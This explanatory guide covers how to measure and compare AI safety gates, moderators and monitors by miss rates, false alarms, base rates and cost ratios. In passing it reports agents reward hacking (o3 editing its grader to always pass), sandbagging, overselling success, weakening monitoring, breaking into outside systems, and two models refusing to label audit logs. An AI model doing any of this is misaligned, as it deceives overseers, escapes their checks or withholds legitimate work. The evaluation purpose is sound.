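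One scaffold, which has the model reason in steps, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The drop was statistically significant but too small to matter by the study's own standard. On factual recall, scores for multiple-choice and open-ended questions differed by only one point, which was not statistically significant. But the comparison used just ten distinct questions and its 95% interval ran from −16 to +15, so Gringras does not treat the result as equivalence. In a post about the research, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras complains that most safety papers fail to distinguish "no significant difference" from "no meaningful difference".

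A scaffold in which several model calls work together was also equivalent to direct use within 2 points on average, but it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. The average is therefore of little use to someone who plans to deploy GPT-5.2.

Showing that two models tie takes more cases than most buyers expect. If the models disagree on 10% of harmful cases and their true miss rates are identical, a tester needs about 2,100 harmful cases for an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. With a 5-point margin, the tester needs about 340. Many buyers will have too few cases for either test and will have to estimate a confidence interval for the difference, then run the cost calculation at both ends of it.

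### Misses that nobody counts

Once a model is in use, staff usually review only the cases it flags. They can then count correct flags and false alarms but not misses, because every miss is among the cases the model didn't flag. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises when the patients who get the definitive examination are mainly those who tested positive.

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions in a month and a gate flags 500 of them. Reviewers find that 50 of the 500 are harmful, so the gate has 450 false alarms and no known misses. The operator then labels a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged actions and finds two harmful ones. At that rate, the gate would have missed about 199 harmful actions. Since it caught 50 of about 249 in all, its miss rate would be near 80%.

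That number is uncertain because it rests on only two harmful actions. The Wilson interval for 2 in 1,000 is 0.05% to 0.73%, or between 55 and 723 misses, which gives a miss rate between 52% and 94%. A more cautious method for very small counts lowers the bottom of the range to about 33%. If one of the two actions turned out to be acceptable, the estimate would halve to about 100 misses, a miss rate of 67%. Even if the sample had contained no harmful actions, the rule of three would still allow for nearly 300 misses, a miss rate of 86%.

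The operator can learn more from the same 1,000 labels by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 4,500 of the unflagged actions seem riskier, because the gate's suspicion score was just below its threshold or because a second model marked them as suspicious. The operator labels 500 of those and 500 of the other 95,000. Each labelled action then represents 9 actions in the riskier group or 190 in the larger one. If reviewers find 20 harmful actions in the riskier group and none in the larger one, the estimate is 20 × 9, or 180 misses. Without this weighting, 20 harmful actions in 1,000 labels would give an estimate of 1,990 misses.

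With 20 harmful actions now to work from, the interval for the riskier group is 117 to 274 misses, so the miss rate is very probably at least 70%, well above the earlier lower bound of 52%. The upper bound barely improves, because a clean sample of 500 from the larger group still allows a rate of up to 0.6%, or 570 further misses among 95,000 actions. Only more labels from that group can bring this figure down. The operator should never skip the larger group on the assumption that it's safe, because it will contain any harmful action that neither the gate nor the second model flags as suspicious.

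Choosing between two gates takes less labelling than measuring either one. Suppose the gate above runs alongside a rival that flags 300 actions, 200 of which the first gate also flags. Reviewers then label only the 400 actions that one gate would stop and the other would allow. They find 30 harmful actions among the 300 that only the first gate flagged, and 5 among the 100 that only the rival flagged. The first gate therefore caught 25 more harmful actions and raised 175 more false alarms on that month's traffic. Harmful actions that both gates allowed don't affect this comparison, but they do affect whether either gate is good enough to use.

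### When another model supplies the answers

Large providers can't have people label millions of conversations, so they often measure one model against another. In Anthropic's "self-assessment" method, for example, the system adds a short instruction to judge the conversation after Claude responds to a user. Claude then returns a brief record of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5 the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

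The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which equals the share of harmful conversations caught only if that classifier is always right. If the classifier makes no false alarms but finds only 80% of the harmful conversations, self-assessment would catch between 62% and 82% of them, depending on how many of the classifier's misses it catches. If the classifier finds only half, the range is 39% to 89%. The 1% figure has a similar weakness if the same classifier decided which conversations were benign, because some of the apparent false alarms would then be real misuse.

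Zhang and colleagues say that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. That is good evidence that self-assessment adds something and that the other methods had been missing misuse nobody had counted. Harm that both models overlook is harder to detect. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it partly for matching that model's priority scores. Training it this way may lead it to miss the same harms that Mythos Preview misses.

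The same report has some evidence against the worry. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the method still caught at least 80% of fraud cases. But this kind of test can't reveal harm that the labels leave out. To find such harm, people would have to label a sample of conversations that neither model flagged.

Even perfect labels would leave open how well a model stops determined attackers. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages were blocked and try other wording. Anthropic uses self-assessment for review after the fact, when attackers don't get that feedback. A buyer who wants to use it to block attacks as they happen should therefore test it that way, with attackers who can see which messages it blocks.

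### How the question is asked

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the test as it was run, but not for how the score might change if the same questions were asked differently. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two forms, multiple choice and open-ended. On the three safety benchmarks in the set, the open-ended form raised scores by about 5 to 20 points.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change |
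|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, for comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The effect also varied enough between models to change which one looked safer. When questions came with answer options, GPT-5.2 avoided sycophancy 57% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 42% of the time. When the models answered freely, Opus 4.6 led by the same 15 points, 75% to 60%.

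These figures don't show that either form makes a model behave more safely. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the written ones, so each gap reflects both the change in question form and the change in scorer. This distinction matters less to a buyer than to a researcher, since either change can reverse a ranking. The practical course is to test models in the form the deployed system will use. A gate that returns "allow" or "block" needs a test with those two answers, and an agent that writes and acts freely needs one that lets it do both.

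A buyer should also check the scoring program. Gringras found that a common shortcut, searching replies for typical refusal phrases, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras also describes a bug in the answer-extraction program that produced a false 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and only reading the models' replies alongside them revealed the error. Before running any statistical test, a buyer can compare replies with scores in this way for a few dozen cases from each cell of the confusion matrix.

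## Working out which model costs less

A trial gives the deployer a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for each candidate, and sometimes these rates are enough to decide between models. A model that is worse than another on both costs more whatever the base rate and cost ratio, so the deployer can drop it before estimating either. Model A missed 10 of the 100 harmful cases, and model C missed 18. If C also raised 70 false alarms to A's 50, the deployer could drop C. If C raised only 30, it would remain a candidate, because some deployers would accept eight more misses to avoid 20 false alarms.

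The comparison should also hold for the types of harm that matter most, since a model that does worse on average may still catch more of the severe cases. A model that makes both errors more often can still be worth using if it is much cheaper to run, or if it is the only one the deployer can run on its own computers.

### Expected cost per case

Usually each of the remaining models is better on one error and worse on the other, and the deployer has to put both errors on one scale. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost λ. Of N cases, πN are harmful, and the model misses a share M of them at a cost of λ each. The other (1 − π)N are acceptable, and the model stops a share FA of them at a cost of 1 each. Adding the two costs and dividing by N gives the expected cost per case:

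R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × M

When 1% of cases are harmful, model A makes 55 false alarms and 1 miss per 1,000 cases, while model B makes 11 false alarms and 5 misses. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors are equivalent to 75 false alarms and B's to 111. If a miss is only five times as bad, the totals are 60 for A and 36 for B.

Somewhere between 5 and 20, then, the two models cost the same. Setting their costs equal and solving for λ gives the break-even cost ratio:

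λ* = (1 − π)/π × (FA of A − FA of B) / (M of B − M of A)

For A and B the second fraction is 0.044/0.40, or 0.111. At a base rate of 10% the first fraction is 9, so the break-even ratio is 1, which is consistent with the models' tie on accuracy. The break-even ratio is 11 at a base rate of 1%, and 111 at 0.1%. A costs less when λ is above the break-even ratio, and B costs less when λ is below it. A deployer therefore needs only enough confidence about which side λ falls on, not its exact value.

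The ratio is the number of extra false alarms the deployer accepts for each miss avoided. If both models have judged the same real traffic, the deployer can calculate it from the counts without knowing the base rate. In the earlier example with a month of logs, the first gate caught 25 more harmful actions than the second and raised 175 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm.

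### Where the formula comes from

The formula is standard in cost-sensitive classification, the study of how to make decisions when some mistakes cost more than others. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) starts from a single case. If it has probability p of being harmful, allowing it has an expected cost of pλ and stopping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Stopping has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 9, the rule is to stop anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the same rule and note that only the relative costs matter, so a deployer can work in dollars, hours or any other unit.

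The formula for R can give correct decisions a cost of zero, even though every stop takes up a reviewer's time, because Elkan shows that any sensible table of costs reduces to one with a single ratio. For a gate, that ratio, λ, is the extra cost of allowing a harmful case rather than stopping it, divided by the extra cost of stopping an acceptable case rather than allowing it. Suppose that reviewing any held action costs $3, holding an acceptable one also causes $7 of delay, and a harmful action that gets through does $200 of damage. Then λ is (200 − 3)/(3 + 7), or 19.7. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. For example, a bank counts the same profit twice if it treats it as a cost of refusing a good customer and also as a gain from approving one.

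Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* applies the expected cost to whole classifiers and derives the condition under which two of them cost the same, which rearranges into the break-even ratio. It also shows that a classifier can be ruled out even when no single rival beats it on both errors. A deployer can send each case to one of two other classifiers at random, which gives error rates between theirs. If some mixture of the two beats the first classifier on both errors, the first classifier is never the cheapest.

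Speech processing researchers widely use expected cost to evaluate systems that verify a speaker's identity or identify the language of a recording. Ferrer regrets that it is rare elsewhere in machine learning, and argues again in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025) that it is more general and easier to interpret than the usual scores. Outside speech processing, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares policies for allocating donated kidneys by their average cost per organ, at seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9, fixed in advance.

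### Safety-Flag's error rates

Hu applied the same formula to content moderation in *Safety-Flag*, first posted in July 2026. The study took about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks:

- BeaverTails: prompts with a model's responses, covering 14 kinds of harm
- XSTest: harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with unsafe ones
- Ethics: short descriptions of moral and immoral actions
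- WildGuard: prompts that include attempts to trick a model
- Aegis: users' exchanges with a model
- ToxiChat: offensive and inoffensive dialogue
- ToxiGen: statements about groups of people

Every model got the same instruction to choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag) and to give its confidence. The correct answers came from the original benchmarks. As a check, Hu had two language models relabel 150 items without seeing those answers. Their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the 25 items from Aegis.

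| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Beaten on both errors by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | – |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% | – |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81.5% | 16.5% | 20.8% | gpt-5.4-mini |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | gpt-5.4-mini, gpt-4.1-mini |
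| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-9B |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | gpt-5.4-mini, gpt-4.1-mini |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | Gemma-2-9B |

Most of these are small open-weight models that were already old when Hu tested them. Their makers released them between 2023 and early 2025, and all but one of the open models have nine billion parameters or fewer. The table is therefore unsuitable for choosing a moderation model for 2027, but Hu published both error rates for every model, so readers can use it to redo the cost comparison.

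Five of the nine models can be ruled out immediately, though some of the margins are too small to rely on. OLMo-2-7B's false-alarm rate is a tenth of a percentage point above gpt-5.4-mini's, a difference of less than one of the roughly 700 benign items. The comparison with gpt-4.1-mini is more reliable, since that model's false-alarm rate was about four points lower and it missed less than half as much harm.

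### A near-tie worked through

Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini were within a point of each other on accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B's false-alarm rate was 8.9 points higher and its miss rate 10.7 points lower, so the second fraction in the break-even formula is 0.089/0.107, or 0.83. The table shows the effect of choosing Qwen2.5-32B over gpt-5.4-mini for 10,000 items.

| Base rate | Misses avoided | Extra false alarms | Break-even cost ratio |
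|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 535 | 445 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 107 | 801 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 54 | 846 | 16 |
| 1% | 11 | 881 | 82 |

At the test's base rate of about 50%, Qwen2.5-32B's errors do less total harm even if a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm. On a forum where 1% of posts are harmful, they do less only if leaving up a harmful post is more than 82 times as bad as flagging an innocent one. The operator of a children's forum might well think it is, but the low miss rate alone doesn't justify choosing Qwen2.5-32B.

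The break-even ratio is uncertain because the error rates are. If the two models' results are treated as separate samples of about 700 harmful and 700 benign items, a 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.5 to 1.4. At a base rate of 10%, the break-even ratio could therefore be from about 4 to 13. That range doesn't affect the choice of model for a deployer who puts λ at 50, but it leaves the choice uncertain for one who puts λ at 8. Each model was also run only once, and Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B in compressed form on four of the seven sets, so the full model might have different error rates.

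### Testing the map of cheapest models

Hu then mapped which model had the lowest cost at five base rates and three cost ratios. Of the 15 cells, Qwen2.5-32B won nine, OLMo-2-7B five and Gemma-2-9B one. OLMo won at a base rate of 1% for all three cost ratios, and at 5% and 10% when the two errors cost the same. Hu recommends OLMo whenever no more than 5% of content is harmful, but on the map Qwen2.5-32B already wins at 5% once a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm.

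OLMo misses 54% of harmful content but still wins some cells on the map, partly because the map covers only the six open general-purpose models. Hu kept gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4.1-mini outside the main ranking as reference models and left them off the map, though Qwen2.5-32B was also outside the ranking and appears on it. Both OpenAI models have lower rates of both errors than OLMo, so OLMo could not have won any cell against them.

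The comparison also omits a moderator that flags nothing. It raises no false alarms but misses every harmful item, so its cost is πλ. The table compares its cost with OLMo's in the five cells that OLMo won, where one unit is one false alarm per 100 items.

| Base rate | Cost ratio | OLMo-2-7B | Flag nothing | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
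| 10% | 1 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 5 | 12.4 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 8.1 |

OLMo did best in all five cells because it flagged the least content of the six models. Flagging even less would have improved the result further, so in these cells an operator would do better to switch OLMo off.

OLMo is never the cheapest option between the cells of the map either. At a base rate of 10%, it costs less than flagging nothing only when the cost ratio is above 1.92, but Qwen2.5-32B is already cheaper than OLMo from 1.74 upwards. A different base rate multiplies both thresholds by the same amount, so the same holds at any base rate. Provost and Fawcett's mixing argument leads to the same result. An operator who sent a random 52% of posts to Qwen2.5-32B and let the rest through unread would have a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 52.5%, both lower than OLMo's.

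The only cell that Gemma-2-9B wins has a similar problem. Half of the content there is harmful, and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Gemma costs 0.511 per item and Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.528, but flagging everything costs 0.500. The gap between Gemma and flagging everything is small enough that a different sample could easily have reversed it, but there is little reason to run a model that does no better than a blanket rule.

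The next table updates the map to include the two OpenAI models and the two blanket rules. Where the winner changes, Hu's winner comes before the arrow and the new winner after it.

| Cost ratio | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo → flag nothing | OLMo → flag nothing | OLMo → gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B → gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B |
| 5 | OLMo → flag nothing | Qwen-32B → gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B → gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B |
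| 10 | OLMo → gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B → gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Gemma → flag everything |

Ten of the 15 winners change. An operator who can't send users' posts to an outside company would have to leave out the OpenAI models. Without them, flagging nothing replaces OLMo as the winner in all five of its cells, flagging everything wins wherever Gemma had won, and Qwen2.5-32B still wins its nine.

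gpt-5.4-mini wins no cell, although it was half of the near-tie. At a base rate of 10%, gpt-4.1-mini is cheaper than gpt-5.4-mini when the cost ratio is below 6.5, and Qwen2.5-32B is cheaper when it is above 7.5. A deployer who compared only the two models with the closest accuracy would usually have bought the wrong one whenever gpt-5.4-mini came out ahead.

Hu also tested four guards, which are models built for moderation, but left them off the map. Their results cover six of the seven sets, because they aren't meant to judge everyday morality. Averaged over those six, Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%, against about 11% and 50% for OLMo. WildGuard 7B had rates of 13.1% and 10.9%, against about 20% and 9% for Qwen2.5-32B. At a base rate of 10%, WildGuard's errors do less total harm than Qwen's until a miss is about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. However,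 WildGuard's training data overlaps with one of the six sets, so it may do less well on new content.

### Allowing everything and blocking everything

Both blanket rules belong in every comparison. They need no testing, because their error rates are known in advance: allowing everything has a false-alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1, and blocking everything has the reverse. Setting a model's cost against theirs gives the range of cost ratios in which it is worth running at all. It beats allowing everything when λ is above

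(1 − π)/π × FA / (1 − M)

and beats blocking everything when λ is below

(1 − π)/π × (1 − FA) / M

When 10% of content is harmful, Qwen2.5-32B is worth running if a miss is between 1.8 and 84 times as bad as a false alarm. The range for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign content, is only 8.3 to 18. These limits rise as harm becomes rarer. When only 1% of content is harmful, Qwen2.5-32B beats allowing everything only if a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

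Some evaluators already build this comparison into their scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests systems that recognise a speaker's voice. Under its plan for the 2024 round (NIST, 2024), it divides each system's expected cost by that of always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is lower. A system that scores above 1 does worse than one that always gives the same answer without listening to the recording. Ferrer recommends the same division and advises discarding any system that scores above 1, or adjusting how it makes its decisions. OLMo's score at a base rate of 10% and a cost ratio of 1 would be 1.42.

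The blanket rules also show the problem with choosing by one type of error alone. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 guard models on 79,331 samples and treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missing harmful content is riskier than raising a false alarm. The best of the 14, a version of Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the harmful content, while blocking everything would catch 100%. Misses may well be worse, but false alarms still matter at any finite cost ratio, and a ranking by recall ignores them.

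Few operators could allow everything. A forum may have a legal duty to moderate, and a company can't let a coding agent run any command it likes. If allowing everything has the lowest expected cost and the operator finds that absurd, the operator has probably set the cost ratio or the base rate too low. An operator who set λ at 5 for a forum with 1% harmful posts would find that none of Hu's nine models was worth running, and would have good reason to reconsider the 5 before buying anything. The next section covers how to estimate both inputs. If the estimates hold up and a blanket rule still has the lowest expected cost, none of the candidate models is good enough for the job.

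### When the formula misleads

R adds up errors one at a time, so the hundredth false alarm of the day counts as much as the first. This no longer holds when people have to review what the model flags. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 posts a day, 1% of them harmful, and its staff can check 1,200. gpt-5.4-mini would flag about 1,040 posts, which the staff could clear. Qwen2.5-32B would flag about 1,930, so the queue would grow by around 730 posts a day. The operator can then set the formula aside and choose the model that catches the most harm within the staff's capacity. Provost and Fawcett also treat a version of this problem. Simply adding up misses can be wrong too. Missing ten harmful steps in one attack may do far more damage than missing ten unrelated ones, and a low average cost doesn't make up for a single miss large enough to close the business.

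A single λ also treats every miss as equally costly. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is therefore 120/22, or about 5.5, for a $100 payment and 5,020/120, or about 42, for a $5,000 payment.

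An average λ is good enough if a model misses the same share of cases at every severity level, but model A does not. It missed 4 of 20 severe cases, 1 of 30 serious ones and 5 of 50 minor ones. If missing one case at each level is as bad as 100, 20 and 2 false alarms respectively, the average λ is 27, and ten misses would count as 270 false alarms. A's ten actual misses count as 430. Giving each severity level its own miss rate, λ and share of cases, then adding up the results, corrects this error.

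The remaining condition is that the error rates measured in the test hold in use. The formula lets a deployer change π while keeping FA and M fixed, which is valid only if the harmful cases and the acceptable cases in use each resemble those in the test. Elkan states this assumption when adjusting probabilities for a new base rate. Hu's results suggest that it can fail badly, since OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails but 16% of those in XSTest. Over all seven sets, at a base rate of 10%, Gemma becomes the better choice over Qwen2.5-32B once a miss is more than about 65 times as bad as a false alarm. On BeaverTails alone that figure is about 11, and on ToxiChat Gemma has higher rates of both errors. These figures are rough because each set has only about 100 items of each kind, but a deployer whose traffic resembles one of the sets would do better to start from that set than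 from the average.

Small changes to the set-up can matter as much as the content. When Hu swapped the letters, so that A meant "don't flag" and B meant "flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on the Ethics items rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. The swap reversed the direction of errors in four of the 12 model-benchmark combinations Hu tried, all four involving OLMo or Gemma. A cost calculation based on the original prompt would have been useless to anyone who deployed OLMo with the letters swapped.

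## Estimating how often harm occurs and what each error costs

The deployer has to supply two numbers for the cost comparison, the base rate and the cost ratio. For an agent, the base rate depends first on what counts as one case. Suppose a coding agent works through 1,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and 20 sessions contain a single harmful action. Harm then occurs in 2% of sessions but 0.02% of actions. The per-action rate applies to a gate that checks every action, and the per-session rate applies to a monitor that reviews the record of a finished session. For an agent that accepts or refuses tasks, each request is one case. The error rates have to use the same unit as the base rate.

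The unit sampled also affects what a sample can show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. Calls from agents that make hundreds of them per job make up much of such a sample, and isolated calls don't reveal how harmless-looking steps combine into a harmful sequence. A deployer who worries about multi-step harm can sample whole sessions and count the harmful actions in each, which gives the rate of harm both per session and per action.

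### Logs, samples and ranges

Most organisations start with their incident log. It helps them learn which kinds of harm occur and what they cost, but it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Ten confirmed incidents in two million actions therefore mean only that the rate of harm is at least 1 in 200,000.

Labelled datasets can also misstate how often harm occurs. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains 10,919 records of agents at work. In 103 of them, an agent tried to get round the rules of its task without being told to. METR found these cases partly by looking into suspicious scores and searching for words such as "cheating", so it warns against treating the frequency of its labels as a base rate.

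A random sample avoids this bias but leaves a wide range of plausible rates. If reviewers find 3 harmful actions in 2,000, the best estimate is 0.15%, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.05% to 0.44%. Models A and B could then break even when a miss is anywhere from 25 to about 220 times as bad as a false alarm. A deployer who thinks a miss is 500 times as bad can stop sampling, because A is the better choice across the whole range. A deployer who thinks it is 100 times as bad needs more labels.

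Published rates from other organisations are a poor substitute. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research nonprofit. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Zhang used the model to find agents that oversold their success or weakened the monitoring of their work without permission. Misconduct counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production.

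| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened monitoring | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Oversold success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rates in the two collections differ by a factor of ten or more, far beyond sampling error, so a company that used either rate for its own engineers could be badly wrong. The rates also depend on the judge, which Zhang tuned to avoid false alarms on severe cases and which may therefore miss some real ones.

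A deployer can correct for a judge's errors if it knows them. A judge flags a share f of cases, made up of the harmful ones it catches and the acceptable ones it flags wrongly, so f = π(1 − M) + (1 − π)FA. Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (f − FA) / (1 − M − FA)

If a judge with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 6.5% of sessions, the estimated base rate of harm is 2%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. It would be 3.3% if the false-alarm rate were 4%, and 0.7% if it were 6%. When harm is rare, most of the effort in estimating how often it occurs goes into measuring the judge's false-alarm rate.

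People also disagree about what counts as harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents and had a language model label them while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45, so the share that needed stopping was 30% or 64%, depending on the reviewer. The reviewers were simulated and the cases unusually hard, but a company should still define harm before counting it. It should also count again when it changes agents. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports findings that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. If so, last year's logs would overstate the rate for this year's agent.

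### What rarity does to alarms

In terms of the base rate and the two error rates, precision (the share of alarms that are real) is:

π(1 − M) / [π(1 − M) + (1 − π)FA]

The next table applies this to a gate with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate that checks 100,000 actions.

| Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
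| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, catching all the harmful ones would raise the gate's precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewers spend about an hour for each harmful action the original gate catches.

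Spending an hour on a false alarm may be worthwhile. SRLabs' *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) reports that about 80% of the findings from the security consultancy's AI code-checking tools are false alarms. SRLabs keeps using the tools because its auditors examine every finding anyway and one real flaw can be worth many wasted checks.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models that read other agents' logs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models as auditors on METR's labelled records. The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does worse than it can. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function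 that graded its work to always give a passing mark.

OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio implies that between 3% and 4% of the logs contained misconduct. An auditor with the same false-alarm rate that caught 98% of severe cases would raise about 2.5 false alarms per catch on traffic like SWE-chat's, where about 2% of sessions contain such cases, and about 50 on traffic like Transluce's, where the rate is 0.1%.

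Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors aren't yet suitable where an operator must catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. But an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate can estimate a 1% base rate only if someone has measured the false-alarm rate precisely. Comparing two agents is easier, because an auditor that makes the same errors on both will overstate both rates by roughly the same amount.

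The sandbagging result is also less certain than the reward-hacking one. METR found no natural examples of deliberate sandbagging, so it instructed a model to underperform and had another model edit the instruction out of the recorded reasoning. METR describes many of these cases as obvious, and auditors may catch fewer subtle ones. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs, so an operator using either as an auditor with that prompt would have had no audit.

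Training can make an auditor raise more false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that an auditor rewarded only for concerning findings learned to make them up. They had to include well-behaved models among its training cases to keep false alarms low.

### How small rates add up over a session

An agent may propose a hundred actions in one session, so even a low false-alarm rate per action can mean frequent interruptions. If false alarms are independent and occur at rate FA, a session of n acceptable actions has at least one with probability 1 − (1 − FA)ⁿ. With a 1% rate and 100 actions, that probability is 63%. For only one such session in ten to be interrupted, the rate would have to be about 0.1%.

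False alarms are rarely independent. A gate that flags a project's unusual build command will flag it every time the agent runs it. If false alarms still averaged one per session but came in bursts of five, they would interrupt only about 18% of sessions. The formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate, and replaying real sessions gives the actual figure.

### What each error costs

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens after the stop:

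- The agent finds another way to do the job, at the cost of some computing and a few seconds.
- A person reviews the action, which takes minutes of work, plus however long the agent waits.
- The job halts. If the agent was working overnight, the operator may lose the whole night.
- A user gets no service. A customer may leave, and a patient may go without advice.

The harm from missing a dangerous action depends largely on whether anyone can undo it, how much it affects, and what safeguards follow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed software practitioners about agents' permissions, suggests that permission prompts should show how recoverable an action is. Anthropic had Claude judge the tool calls in its sample and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A wrong command may affect one test file or every customer's account. Later safeguards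 reduce the expected damage. If a code review catches half of the harmful changes that a gate allows, the expected damage per miss falls by about half.

Both costs are averages, and rare outcomes can account for most of each. In this invented example, a gate guards an agent that maintains a company's software.

| Outcome | Share of that error | Cost each | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
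| False alarm: agent retries | 90% | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| False alarm: person reviews | 9% | $3 | $0.27 |
| False alarm: overnight job halts | 1% | $200 | $2.00 |
| Miss: restored from backup | 80% | $100 | $80 |
| Miss: a day's repairs | 19% | $2,000 | $380 |
| Miss: customer data lost | 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 |

The average false alarm costs about $2.30 and the average miss $2,460, so the cost ratio is roughly 1,060. More than four fifths of each average comes from an outcome that occurs in 1% of cases. A deployer who priced only the typical case would compare $0.05 with $100 and get a ratio of 2,000. Letting the agent work on another task while it waits for approval would nearly eliminate the $2.00 that waiting adds to the average false alarm, raising the true ratio to around 7,800.

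A safeguard also costs money when it makes no errors. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hall and Thompson, the METR team that investigated had about 1,300 agent transcripts to review and spent about $400,000 on AI analysis.

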